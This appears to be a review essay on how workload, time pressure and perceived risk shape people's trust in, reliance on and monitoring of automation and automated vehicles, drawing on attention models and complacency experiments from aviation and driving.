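# How task context and environmental demands shape reliance on automated systems and autonomous vehicles

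## What do trust, reliance and monitoring mean, and how are they measured?

Automation is any system that takes over all or part of a task a person would otherwise do. Examples include an autopilot, a car that keeps its own lane, and a program that advises a doctor on a diagnosis. People who use such systems have to decide how closely to watch them and whether to act on their output. Those decisions depend on the quality of the system and on circumstances such as how busy the person is, how much time there is to decide, and how dangerous the situation looks.

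A driver on an empty motorway lets her car steer and control its speed while she sits back and looks at her phone. Twenty minutes later, traffic pours in from a slip road, and she has both hands on the wheel and a foot over the brake. The software and her history with it are the same. She may trust the car less in the merge, or she might trust it just as much but think a mistake would be more serious there. To tell these cases apart, researchers need separate terms for what she thinks of the car (trust), what she lets it do (reliance) and how closely she watches it (monitoring).

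### Trust is an attitude, reliance is behaviour

The most widely used definition of trust comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which describes it as the attitude that an agent, either a person or a machine, will help someone reach their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". People don't need trust when nothing is uncertain or nothing is at stake, so experimenters have to put something at risk. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) lists some of the ways they have done this, including performance bonuses and a convoy that might come under simulated attack. Volunteers in a driving simulator face no risk of a real crash, so their vulnerability is partly make-believe.

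Other writers have used the word "trust" for a willingness to take a risk, or for the risky act itself. Lee and See separated these meanings using a framework from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions turn into behaviour as far as circumstances allow. In this framework, trust is an attitude, while reliance is the behaviour of letting the system act, or acting on its output, without checking or overriding it. An operator who trusts a system and intends to use it may still not rely on it, because there is no time to switch it on or because doing so takes more effort than it saves. Conversely, according to *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022), an operator under very high workload is likely to rely on an automated assistant even without trusting it.

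Compliance is a narrower term, for doing what an alert or prompt from the system asks, such as braking when a collision warning sounds.

Whether following the system is a mistake depends on whether the system is right:

| | The person follows the system | The person does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| The system is right | Appropriate reliance | Disuse: the person gives up help that would have worked |
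| The system is wrong or beyond its limits | Overreliance | Appropriate refusal: the person catches the error |

Lee and See give real examples of people relying on automation too much and too little. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost part of the benefit. Automation bias is overreliance on automated advice and alerts. For example, a doctor might accept a program's wrong diagnosis, or overlook a tumour because the program didn't flag it.

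The table has no separate cell for complacency, which means monitoring a system less than its failure rate and the stakes warrant, so that the person misses failures or notices them late. A complacent driver can go for hours without an error while the car drives correctly, and her lapse shows only when the car does something wrong. *Trust in automated vehicles* (2023), an overview by university and BMW researchers, notes that some writers use the word to mean too much trust. Defining complacency as too little monitoring leaves its cause open. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping phenomena in which attention plays the central part.

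The table also shows why the rate of reliance alone reveals little about whether reliance is appropriate. Suppose an aid gives 100 pieces of advice and 90 are right. One person accepts exactly those 90. Another accepts 80 of the right ones and all 10 of the wrong ones. Both have followed the aid 90 times, but the first has made no errors and the second has made 20, by rejecting 10 right pieces of advice and accepting 10 wrong ones. An experimenter therefore has to know when the system was right and report the two rows separately. The yes-or-no coding is still a simplification, as Lee and See concede, because people often hand over some functions to a system and keep others.

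For trust, the matching idea is calibration, which is how closely a person's trust corresponds to what the system can do. Trust above that level is overtrust, and trust below it is distrust. Lee and See add the idea of resolution, which is how finely a person's trust varies with the system's capability. With poor resolution, a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. The driver in the example could then be well calibrated on the motorway and overtrust the system two junctions later, even though her level of trust hasn't changed.

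### How the situation enters into trust

Many studies of automated driving start from a model of trust that Hoff and Bashir developed in 2015 from a review of experiments. *Assessing Drivers' Trust in Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2022) summarises the model's three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation, and it varies with culture, age, gender and personality. Learned trust comes from what the person knows of the system, at first through its reputation or experience with similar technology, and later through its performance in use. Situational trust depends on present circumstances.

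The external circumstances that Zhang and colleagues list are the type and complexity of the system, the difficulty of the task, workload, perceived risks and benefits, the organisational setting and how the task is framed. For a driver, these are mostly weather, traffic and the complexity of the road. The internal factors are self-confidence, expertise, mood and attentional capacity. Fatigue is not on their list, though it presumably reduces a driver's attentional capacity.

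These layers are hard to separate in practice. *Trust in automated vehicles* criticises the model for drawing no clear line between situational and learned trust, since people learn about a system only by encountering it in particular situations. Researchers also disagree about where one situation ends and another begins for a driver. The same overview describes a road study in which 15 drivers made ten drives over two months using adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the car ahead. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive and was stable after the fifth. A general question about trust would detect that plateau but could easily miss a dip in trust at a busy junction.

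Task difficulty and workload are both listed among the external factors, but they are distinct. Task load is the set of demands that the environment or the experimenter places on a person. Workload is the effort the person experiences or expends in meeting them. An experimenter can set task load, for example by adding cars to the road, but can only measure workload, which will differ between a daily commuter and a learner at the same junction. *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance* (2025) models this distinction with task complexity as an input and the driver's workload, trust and perceived risk as responses to it, each changing at a rate that varies from person to person.

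Perceived risk is how likely and how bad the person thinks a harmful outcome is at that moment. It can also differ from difficulty, since a straight road beside a cliff is easy to drive but frightening. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) therefore had participants give each driving scene separate ratings from 0 to 10 for the risk of harm and the difficulty of driving.

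### What the driver still has to do

The Society of Automotive Engineers sorts driving automation into six levels, numbered 0 to 5. These levels matter for reliance because they differ in what they leave to the human. Up to Level 2, the human is still the driver and must supervise throughout. Level 2 (partial automation) combines adaptive cruise control with lane centring. At Level 3 (conditional automation), the car drives itself within set conditions and the driver may look away, but must resume control when the car issues a takeover request, for instance on the approach to roadworks. Vehicles at Levels 4 and 5, such as driverless taxis, do not depend on anyone taking over.

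The same behaviour therefore means different things at different levels of automation. Reading a phone, for example, is a secondary task, which is anything a driver does other than driving. At Level 2 it is a lapse in monitoring, but at Level 3 the driver is allowed to do it until a takeover request, and what matters then is how well she can resume driving.

### What the measures catch and what they miss

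Researchers cannot observe trust directly, so they mostly ask people about it. A typical instrument is a 12-item checklist that people answer on a seven-point scale after a trial. Kohn and colleagues object that such scales reduce a changing attitude to a single value, and that novice researchers too often write their own questions without validating them. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* adds that many surveys mix questions about attitudes with questions about intentions. Memory also distorts the answers, because people rate the whole drive after it ends. Researchers have since developed a scale specifically for situational trust in automated driving.

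The standard questionnaire for workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). Despite its name, it measures workload in the sense used here, through six ratings: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand, performance, effort and frustration. Experimenters usually give it after the task, as Pearson (2016) did with a group of students. The total score can hide which ratings changed. In *Operators' cognitive performance under extreme hot-humid exposure and its physiological-psychological mechanism* (2024), the total score and the rating of time pressure were both lower in one test condition than in another, but mental demand did not differ significantly. Someone who saw only the total might have concluded that the work had become mentally easier. Asking for ratings during the task records workload closer to when it is experienced, but the interruption adds a small demand. *OSU-Wing PIC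 Phase I Evaluation* (2024) had pilots rate seven components of workload three and six minutes into each task, and rescaled the answers for comparison with objective estimates.

Eye movements come closest to a direct record of monitoring. A camera can log how often and for how long a driver looks at the road, but not what the driver understands. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) imagines a car that asks its driver to look ahead at roadworks. The driver glances up and answers that he is ready. He may look at the blocked lane because he understands the problem or only because the car asked him to.

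To find the failure detection rate, experimenters make the automation fail at chosen moments and record how many failures people notice and how quickly. This measure of monitoring comes closest to what complacency means, but it needs a comparison because people also miss faults when they do the whole job by hand. Some faults are also hard to see even when people look carefully. Staged failures have to be fairly frequent to yield enough data, and people learn to watch more closely when failures are frequent.

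*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) measured reliance among US Army aviators by how long they kept automation engaged, which is easy to log. It separated compliance, where the aviator engaged the automation after a prompt, from delegation, where the aviator engaged it unprompted. Engagement time does not show how closely someone is monitoring the system while it is on. Switching a system on may also depend on different factors than relying on one that is always present. *The influence of trust, self-confidence and task difficulty on automation use*, a dissertation, finds signs in earlier research that task difficulty affects reliance on an always-present system but not whether people switch one on.

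To measure reliance on AI advice, researchers often let a person answer, show the advice, and count how often the person switches to it when the two disagree. This shows clearly when advice changed an answer, but it leaves out every case in which the person agreed from the start. It also doesn't show whether people switched because they trusted the aid or because they doubted themselves. Unless the experimenter separates right advice from wrong, the count also can't distinguish appropriate reliance from misplaced reliance, as with the two people who each accepted 90 answers.

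Takeover time runs from the takeover request, or from the critical event if there is no request, to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. Researchers compare it with the time budget, which is the time from the request until the car would reach the hazard or its own limit. A driver with a short takeover time may have grabbed the wheel before she understood the scene. Feng calls the first control input an incomplete measure of readiness because looking, understanding and the ability to control the car return at different speeds.

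Some laboratories also measure heart rate or skin conductance. Zhang and colleagues recorded both from 26 people in a driving simulator. On more complex roads, heart rate rose (r = 0.64) while the skin-conductance peaks they took as a sign of stimulation fell (r = −0.60). If both signals tracked nervousness, they should have moved together. Ranes and colleagues excluded physiological signals from their measures of trust, reasoning that these reflect stress.

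### Why a trust rating is not evidence of reliance

Much research has treated trust and reliance as interchangeable. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* describes most behavioural measures of trust as assuming that people who trust a system follow its advice more, monitor it less and hand it more decisions.

Some evidence supports this. *Trust in automated vehicles* cites an experiment by Hergeth and colleagues that found a strong relationship between drivers' trust ratings and how often they checked on the automation. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* also finds that trust and reliance generally rise together, though the strength of the link varies widely. The strongest challenge comes from Patton and Wickens (2024) in *The relationship of trust and dependence*. They reviewed the correlations across people and found them quite low on average, so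 people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more. Trust ratings also failed to predict use among the army aviators. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites further studies in which ratings did not match behaviour, including one on a conversational bot whose researchers called the mismatch the "trust reliance paradox".

A review of many studies deserves more weight here than a single strong result. A weak link between trust ratings and reliance also makes sense, because people rate the system as a whole afterwards, when they have time to think, but rely on it in the middle of a task, with whatever time and attention they have left. The link can even appear in one condition of an experiment and disappear in another. In *Situational Awareness, Drivers Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance* (2019), drivers who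 trusted the car more did much better on a secondary task in the condition designed to give them high awareness of their surroundings. Trust made almost no difference in the conditions with little or no such support.

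## Why would the situation change how much people rely on automation?

Trust ratings predict reliance poorly, so something else must also affect whether people watch a system, check it or let it run. The situation could do so in several ways. Busy people may have no attention left for the automation, or may decide that checking it isn't worth the time. People may doubt that they can do a hard task by hand. Danger may make them more watchful, or more eager for help. Parasuraman and Riley reviewed the research in 1997 and concluded that trust, mental workload and risk can all influence whether people use automation, but that these factors interact and people differ so widely that use is hard to predict. Experiments can still test these explanations, because the explanations sometimes predict opposite results.

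### Limited attention

A person can look at only one place at a time, so watching the automation means looking away from something else. The SEEV model, which the psychologist Christopher Wickens and others have developed since 2001, predicts where people look from salience, effort, expectancy and value. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, give the equation that they built into a NASA simulation of pilots:

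P = (s × S) − (ef × EF) + (ex × EX) + (v × V)

P is the chance that the person looks at an area, such as the road or a display. The capital letters stand for properties of the area, and the small letters are weights that set how strongly each property guides the person's attention.

Salience (S) is how much an event stands out, as a flashing warning does. Effort (EF) is the work of moving the eyes or head to the area. Gore and colleagues calculate it as the angle from the current point of gaze divided by 90 degrees, up to a maximum of 1. Expectancy (EX) is how often the person expects something to change there, which modellers estimate from the actual rate of events. Value (V) is how important it is to see an event there, or how serious it would be to miss it. P is easier to think of as the attractiveness of one area compared with others, as Wickens (2015) does, because nothing in the sum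 keeps it between 0 and 1, even though Gore and colleagues call it a probability.

Value depends on what the person is trying to do. In an example from Gore and colleagues, a pilot has to avoid collisions (weighted 0.8) and hold speed and heading (weighted 0.2). The front window has an importance of 0.6 for the first task and 0.1 for the second, so its value is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5. The main flight display helps only with speed and heading, where its importance is 0.4, so its value is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08.

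The task weights must add up to 1, so a second task draws attention away from the first by lowering its weight. If a driver's only task is supervising a partially automated car, supervision has a weight of 1. If she starts to answer a message that matters two-thirds as much to her, the weights become 0.6 for supervision and 0.4 for the message. The road is as dangerous as before, but its value in the equation has fallen by 40%. The phone also has a high expectancy because new text keeps appearing on it. If the phone is 45 degrees away from the road, each glance back to the road has an effort of 0.5.

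Heavy traffic should have the opposite effect, because more is happening on the road and more of it matters. The model therefore separates two ways of being busy. *The influence of trust, self-confidence and task difficulty on automation use* similarly separates load on the main task from load from elsewhere, but puts fog and traffic in the second group. That grouping is unhelpful for predicting monitoring because traffic gives drivers a reason to watch the road, unlike a phone, which gives them a reason to look away.

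The model has predicted pilots' attention fairly well. In *NT-SEEV* (Wickens, Sebok, Bzostek and colleagues, 2009), its predictions of how pilots would distribute their attention in a realistic, automated 747 cockpit correlated at 0.85 with what they did. Support for its account of expectancy is more mixed. *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) pooled 25 simulator studies in which something unexpected happened, such as another aircraft straying onto the runway. Pilots missed 48% of the truly surprising events, meaning the first failure in an experiment, and 29% of those that followed an earlier failure. However, that difference came from events outside the window, where the miss rates were 50% and 23%. Inside the cockpit, pilots missed 41% of both kinds. A version of SEEV extended to predict noticing produced miss rates that correlated at 0.73 with the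 observed rates, but across only six conditions.

A driver can also stare at the road while thinking about a phone call, so eye position is only part of attention. In *Multiple Resource Modeling of Task Interference in Vehicle Control, Hazard Awareness*, Horrey and Wickens predict how much two tasks will interfere with each other based on how difficult they are and how much they compete for the same limited resources. On this view, reading a message should harm monitoring more than listening to an equally difficult one, since reading and monitoring both need the eyes.

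### The cost of checking

Even a person with attention to spare may have good reason not to check. A check takes time, and most checks of a reliable system find nothing wrong. A simple inequality shows when checking is worthwhile:

(1 − r) × L > k × c

Here r is the system's reliability (the probability that it is right), L is the loss from an uncaught error, c is the time a check takes, and k is the value of that time per unit. The left side is the person's expected loss if she doesn't check, and the right side is the value of the time she would spend checking.

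In an invented example, a system is right 90% of the time. A check takes 4 seconds, and an uncaught error is as bad as losing 60 seconds of ordinary working time. When the user is busy, each second is worth twice as much to her, so k rises from 1 to 2.

| Situation | Expected loss without a check | Cost of a check | Better choice | Checking pays if reliability is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 0.10 × 60 = 6 | 1 × 4 = 4 | Check | 93% |
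| Busy | 0.10 × 60 = 6 | 2 × 4 = 8 | Skip | 87% |
| Busy, with the stakes doubled | 0.10 × 120 = 12 | 2 × 4 = 8 | Check | 93% |

The system is equally reliable in all three rows, and the person's opinion of it need not change. She should still check it in the first and third rows and skip the check in the second.

When someone is busy, checking an automated system may not be worth the time. If she skips the check, she will miss the system's errors, and an experimenter who sees only the missed errors could easily call her complacent. To show that she was, the experimenter would need to know what else she could have done with the time.

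The inequality describes when checking is worthwhile. People don't calculate it while driving, and their habits may bring them close to it or leave them well short. It also assumes that a check always finds the error. If a check finds only 60% of errors, the expected saving in the quiet situation falls from 6 to 3.6, which is less than the cost of 4, so checking is no longer worthwhile. Hurried checks probably find fewer errors, so pressure could discourage checking in a second way.

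Checking an automated aid's advice can also do harm, because the person may overrule correct advice. *The influence of trust, self-confidence and task difficulty on automation use* cites several studies in which people working with an automated aid were less accurate than the aid would have been alone, because they failed to recognise when its recommendations were correct.

People decide how much to rely on automation using their own estimate of its reliability, which can be wrong. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, re-analysed three experiments in which students classified ships with an automated aid and, after each ship, estimated the chance that the aid would get the next one right. The aid's reliability changed without warning. In one condition it fell from 90% to 30% for 40 ships and then recovered. The students'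 estimates followed these changes but lagged behind and never fully caught up. The most recent outcomes had a large effect on the estimates.

In the example above, suppose one recent error lowers the person's estimate of r from 0.90 to 0.80. Her expected loss doubles to 12, so she should check even when busy. Strickland and colleagues note that weather can change the reliability of systems that help air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart. If bad weather makes a system less reliable and a controller's estimate lags behind, the controller will skip checks that have become worthwhile.

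If trust reflects a person's estimate of a system's reliability, people who trust a system more should check it less. The dissertation on task difficulty averaged published correlations between trust and monitoring, as measured by eye movements, and found −0.31, which fits that prediction. But the average is fragile. It rests on three correlations, one of them from only six people, and it leaves out a correlation of +0.35 from a study in which people had to click to see more information. The dissertation excluded that study because clicking and interpreting what appears takes more effort than a glance.

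The checking inequality and the SEEV model overlap a good deal. L resembles value and c resembles effort, and Wickens traces SEEV to earlier models of how an ideal observer would sample information. Unlike SEEV, the inequality leaves out salience, although a flashing light draws the eye whether or not it is worth looking at. The inequality also treats a skipped check as a choice, but a person whose attention is fully occupied may never have considered checking.

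### Trust against self-confidence

Deciding whether to use automation is different from deciding how closely to watch it. In *Trust, control strategies and allocation of function in human-machine systems*, Lee and Moray (1992) studied how operators responded to faults in a system they could run either manually or automatically. They proposed that the choice depends on operators' trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in controlling the system by hand. In its simplest form, the idea is that people use automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves. Lee's doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), examined the same two attitudes.

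Suppose an operator rates her trust in the automation at 6 out of 10 and her confidence in working by hand at 8, so she works by hand. The task then gets harder. Her confidence falls to 5 while her trust stays at 6, and she switches the automation on. Her trust rating alone can't explain the change, which may be one reason trust ratings predict reliance so poorly.

Under this theory, a harder task should make people use automation more only if it lowers their confidence in their own ability below their trust in the automation. The difficulty may lower their trust too. Fog makes driving harder for a person, but she may suspect that it also blinds the car's cameras. If her confidence falls from 8 to 5 and her trust falls from 6 to 4, she should keep driving by hand, because her confidence is still higher than her trust.

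A harder task may not lower people's self-confidence. In the first of the dissertation's three experiments, people managed a simulated warehouse while doing two tasks at once, with an easier and a harder version. The more their trust in the automation exceeded their self-confidence, the more they used it. The harder version didn't increase use, but it didn't reduce self-confidence either. This is compatible with Lee and Moray's account, because the drop in self-confidence that should have led people to switch the automation on never occurred. A study of task difficulty therefore needs to measure self-confidence to count as evidence for or against that account.

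The account also explains little about how people monitor automation. An operator who doubts herself may switch the automation on and then watch it closely, because she doubts the automation too.

### Perceived risk

A frightening situation raises L, the loss from an uncaught error, so it should make people check more, but it could also make them depend on the automation more. The dissertation suggests that when a task becomes very difficult, the operator is almost forced to depend on the automation to perform acceptably, whatever she thinks of the automation. A pilot descending through cloud towards a short runway might leave the autopilot on precisely because a mistake would be so serious.

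An extension of the inequality shows how both can be true. Suppose the person can leave the task to the automation, which is right with probability r, or do it herself, being right with probability m but spending h extra seconds. Doing it herself pays when:

(m − r) × L > k × h

If r is again 0.90, with k = 1 and h = 4, a person who is right 95% of the time by hand gains 0.05 × 60 = 3 from taking over, which isn't worth the 4 extra seconds. If the stakes double, she gains 6 and should take over. For a person who is right only 80% of the time, taking over adds 6 to the expected loss at the original stakes and 12 when they double, not counting the extra time. She should leave the automation on in both cases, and she has more reason to do so when the stakes are higher.

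Higher stakes push people towards whichever they believe is more reliable, the automation or themselves. A driver who thinks she handles roadworks better than her car does should take the wheel as the danger rises, and a pilot flying in cloud should leave the autopilot on if he thinks it flies the approach better than he can. Higher stakes also give both more reason to check the automation while it is in control, provided they could correct any error they found.

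Explanations based on risk can fit any result, because researchers can say that people who use the automation more under threat needed help and that people who use it less were being careful. To predict the result, an experimenter has to ask people beforehand how well they think the automation would do and how well they would do themselves.

### Where the predictions conflict

| Change in the situation | Limited attention | Cost of checking | Trust against self-confidence | Perceived risk |
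|---|---|---|---|---|
| A demanding second task | Less monitoring | Less checking, unless the stakes are high enough | More use if working by hand now seems too hard | Little change, unless the situation feels more dangerous |
| Heavier traffic | More looking at the road | More checking if errors seem likelier or more serious, less if time is short | More use if confidence falls below trust | More checking, with control going to whichever seems more reliable |
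| Higher stakes, same task load | More looking at what matters | More checking | No direct prediction | More checking, with control going to whichever seems more reliable |
| A more conspicuous warning | Faster noticing | No change, unless the check becomes quicker or an error seems likelier | No direct prediction | More checking if the warning makes the situation feel dangerous |

Studies that seem to contradict each other may have measured different parts of the same response. For example, heavy traffic could lead a driver to watch the road more and also to leave the automation on for longer, because she doubts she would drive better herself. Researchers who logged only how long the system was on would report that traffic increased her reliance, while those who tracked only her eyes would report that she relied on the car less because she monitored it more closely.

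People may skip checks on automation because their attention is limited or because checking takes time they could use for something else. Combining a demanding second task with high stakes helps distinguish these explanations. If people skip checks because their time is valuable, a large enough penalty for missed errors should make them resume checking. SEEV also predicts that people will pay more attention to the automation when the stakes rise, but only if they have attention to spare. The dissertation describes a "red line" of workload, beyond which a person has no spare mental resources and performance falls as demands increase. Past that line, a bigger penalty should have little effect, or should improve monitoring only by worsening performance on the second task. An experimenter can test this by holding the second task constant, varying the penalty and scoring both tasks.

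The two explanations also make different predictions about a quiet shift with nothing else to do. If the time it takes to check the automation determines how often people check, they should check frequently, because they have time to spare. SEEV predicts that they will check infrequently when the display hardly ever changes, because people look less at places where they expect nothing to happen.

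## Do people monitor automation less when they have other tasks?

People can monitor automation very well when they have nothing else to do. In an experiment that much later research on complacency builds on, people caught about 97% of an automated system's failures when monitoring it was their only task. When they also had two manual tasks, some caught only about a third.

### The flight simulation experiment

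Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, ran two experiments in which a total of 40 people worked on a computer-based flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. In the multiple-task experiment, each person used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, switched pumps on and off to keep fuel tanks at the right level, and watched engine gauges. An automatic routine also monitored the gauges and normally detected any malfunction, but at planned moments it failed to, and the person had to spot the abnormal reading and respond.

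The researchers varied the routine's reliability, meaning the percentage of malfunctions it detected. Reliability stayed either high or low for some people and alternated between the two every 10 minutes for others. After about 20 minutes with the automation, people with constant reliability caught 33% of the routine's failures, while people with variable reliability caught 82%. In the other experiment, people had only the gauges to watch, and they caught about 97% of the failures whether reliability varied or not.

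Published accounts disagree about how reliable the automation was in the 1993 experiment. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, gives the two levels as 88% and 52%. *Automation-induced monitoring inefficiency* (Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, 1997), a follow-up with the same task, used 87.5% and 56.25%, meaning the automation handled 14 and 9 of every 16 malfunctions. No whole number out of 16 gives 52%, so the 1993 experiment probably used the same levels as the follow-up.

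These figures allow a rough estimate of how many malfunctions both the automation and the person missed. If the 33% detection rate holds for people whose automation was constantly 87.5% reliable, the automation missed 12.5% of malfunctions and the person missed two-thirds of those, so about 8% went unnoticed. Automation that alternated between the two levels missed 28% on average, but the person missed only 18% of those, so about 5% went unnoticed. The less reliable automation may have been safer overall because the people using it kept monitoring it.

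The contrast between one task and three has some weaknesses. It compares people in separate experiments, and those who only watched the gauges were so close to perfect that a change in reliability could hardly have made a visible difference. It also doesn't show how well busy people would have done without automation. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment that tested this. People caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people who monitored by hand.

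### Does the result hold up with other displays and tasks?

In the 1993 experiment the gauges were at the edge of the screen and the manual tasks in the middle, so people may have missed failures because they were looking elsewhere. Singh and colleagues moved the gauges to the centre. Twelve people who were not pilots did the same three jobs over two days, six using automation with constant reliability and six using automation with variable reliability. For the last 20 minutes the researchers switched the automation off to simulate a catastrophic failure. The constant-reliability group again monitored poorly, while the variable-reliability group did not. In SEEV terms, the move cut the effort of looking at the gauges to almost nothing, yet poor monitoring persisted. However, with six people in each group, the experiment could have detected only a large benefit from moving the display.

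*Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019) reports a larger experiment, in which 96 people supervised several automated displays under both high and low workload. The displays were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. People caught fewer failures when workload was high. They also overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. Limited attention may explain this difference, because a false alarm draws people's eyes to the display, while they have to check it unprompted to catch a miss.

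Foroughi and colleagues found that the detection rate hardly changed with reliability, which does not fit well with the earlier results. This is possibly because everyone in their experiment watched all three displays at once, and a person who scans several displays as a set may not adjust to each one separately. In a flight simulation with 120 non-pilots, Singh, Tiwari and Singh did find more complacency when reliability was constant and high.

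If people monitor automation less because they have other tasks, people with no other tasks should monitor about as well with automation as without it. Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, instead expected a computer aid to make people dependent and careless, particularly towards the end of a long session. Forty students watched a simulated radar screen for two hours, with eight aircraft on each of two flight paths. They had to notice when two aircraft on the same path were at the same altitude. Half the students had an aid that announced such pairs, and the researchers warned them that it would sometimes miss one.

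The aid missed two of the 24 pairs, one in the first half-hour and one near the end, which made it about 92% reliable. All 40 students caught the first pair it missed. The second was caught by 15 of the 20 students who had the aid and 16 of the 20 who didn't.

Students with the aid took longer to notice the early miss than students without it (28.2 seconds on average against 14.1), which is some evidence of complacency. For the late miss, the difference was not statistically significant (26.0 seconds against 23.9). The aided students may have become more careful after the early miss, although the unaided students had also slowed down by then. Thackray and Touchstone suggest that the students took their role as a backup seriously because the instructions had stressed it. Each pair also stayed on the screen for 90 seconds, which gave even an inattentive student several chances to spot it.

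The aid was at least as reliable as the better automation in the flight simulation, but people caught almost all of its failures. The comparison is loose because the displays, instructions and time limits all differed. Even so, reliability alone seems unlikely to make people stop monitoring automation within a couple of hours.

### When failures are rare

The automation in the 1993 experiment missed at least one malfunction in eight, a rate no airline would accept. Frequent failures keep people watchful, so laboratory results may overstate how closely people monitor automation that almost never fails.

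In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) had the automation fail only once in a session. About half of the people doing several tasks noticed the failure. Similarly, pilots missed 48% of the first failures in the pooled simulator studies of surprising events.

Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, also tested whether people would catch a single failure, this time over three sessions. Participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several cockpit displays. They monitored very poorly at realistic levels of reliability, and did worse as they gained experience with the system and when the monitoring itself took more thought. As reliability went up, their trust rose and their monitoring declined. Bailey's earlier dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency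 Potential, and Task Complexity*, appears to describe the same two studies. It also reports that people who expressed more trust, more confidence and more frequent use of automation were worse monitors overall.

Every participant in these studies had to fly by hand, so the studies cannot show how well people would have done if they only had to watch the displays. But they suggest that the problem grows as automation approaches the reliability of real equipment. The effect of experience is particularly worrying because pilots and other professionals use their systems for far longer than a few laboratory sessions.

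Recent research has begun to use more reliable automation. In *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust*, a NASA-supported presentation from 2025, Yamani describes the error rates of about 30% in previous experiments as unrealistically high. One experiment in the same programme compared perfect automation with three versions that were 70% reliable, and trust grew over the session only with the perfect automation. A laboratory system that fails often may therefore never give people the long, error-free experience that precedes a failure in real life.

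In Yamani's next experiment, people monitor highly reliable automation for air taxis and similar aircraft while entering data. They also respond to a repeated signal, a standard way of measuring workload. The experiment tests whether their workload and readiness to intervene change. Yamani describes the design but gives no results.

Rare failures also create a statistical problem, because researchers get only one or two chances to see each person miss one. Eye movements and other continuous measures help because they show how someone monitors between failures. *Near-Perfect Automation* (Sibley, Devlin and colleagues, 2021) recommends collecting several such measures from each operator in real time.

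### Where the attention goes

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded from their review that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated task for a person's attention. On their account, people actively move their attention to the manual tasks. This would be tempting in the flight simulation because the target drifts away within seconds if a person ignores the joystick, whereas the automation usually deals with any problem if she ignores the gauges.

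The 1993 results suggest that people didn't miss the failures just because three tasks were too much for them. Everyone in the multiple-task experiment had the same manual tasks, but people whose automation varied in reliability caught 82% of the failures, while people whose automation had constant reliability caught 33%. If the manual tasks had used up all of their attention, both groups should have done badly. The constant-reliability group could apparently have monitored better, but gave the gauges less attention.

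Eye tracking supports this reading. Merritt and colleagues cite several studies in which people who missed automation failures had looked less at the part of the screen that showed the automated process. They also point out that other work can pull attention away from automation even when a person doesn't trust it much.

If people whose automation had constant reliability moved their attention to the manual tasks, they should have done those tasks better, but Singh and colleagues looked for this trade-off and found no evidence of it. Their groups were very small, and extra attention may not have improved performance much if people were already tracking well. Still, without a gain on the manual tasks, it is hard to be sure where the attention went.

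Another theory is that people learn complacency. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* uses a simulated learning network to explain both the decline in monitoring and the improvement that follows when people periodically take back control. A learning process would explain why detection in the 1993 experiment differed only after about 20 minutes, even though the manual tasks competed for attention from the start. The two theories are compatible, because people may learn which task they can safely neglect.

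Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and they concluded that simple practice doesn't overcome it. On the attentional account, this is because neglecting the manual tasks still causes problems sooner than neglecting the automated one, even for people who have practiced doing them together.

### Is it really complacency?

In *Attention and complacency*, Moray and Inagaki (2000) objected that a missed failure doesn't prove that someone monitored too little. A person with several things to watch can't look at them all at once, so even perfect monitoring will miss some events. Suppose an operator's other tasks mean she should check a gauge every 20 seconds, and each fault is visible for 10 seconds. She will miss about half of the faults even if she keeps to that schedule. To call her complacent, researchers would have to show that she checked less often than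 the best schedule required.

The objection is sound, and it applies to any study that counts only missed failures. Merritt and colleagues note a related problem: researchers reason in a circle when they infer complacency only from an error and then use complacency to explain the error. Eye tracking avoids this circularity because it measures monitoring separately from whether people catch failures. But it shows only that some people looked less than others, not how much looking would have been enough.

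*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* attempts to set a standard for how people should monitor automation. The model rates the efficiency of each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, and finds the most efficient. When the researchers applied it to existing data, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored less efficiently than they could have. This supports the claim that they were complacent, but their monitoring became more efficient over time, and growing complacency should have made it less efficient.

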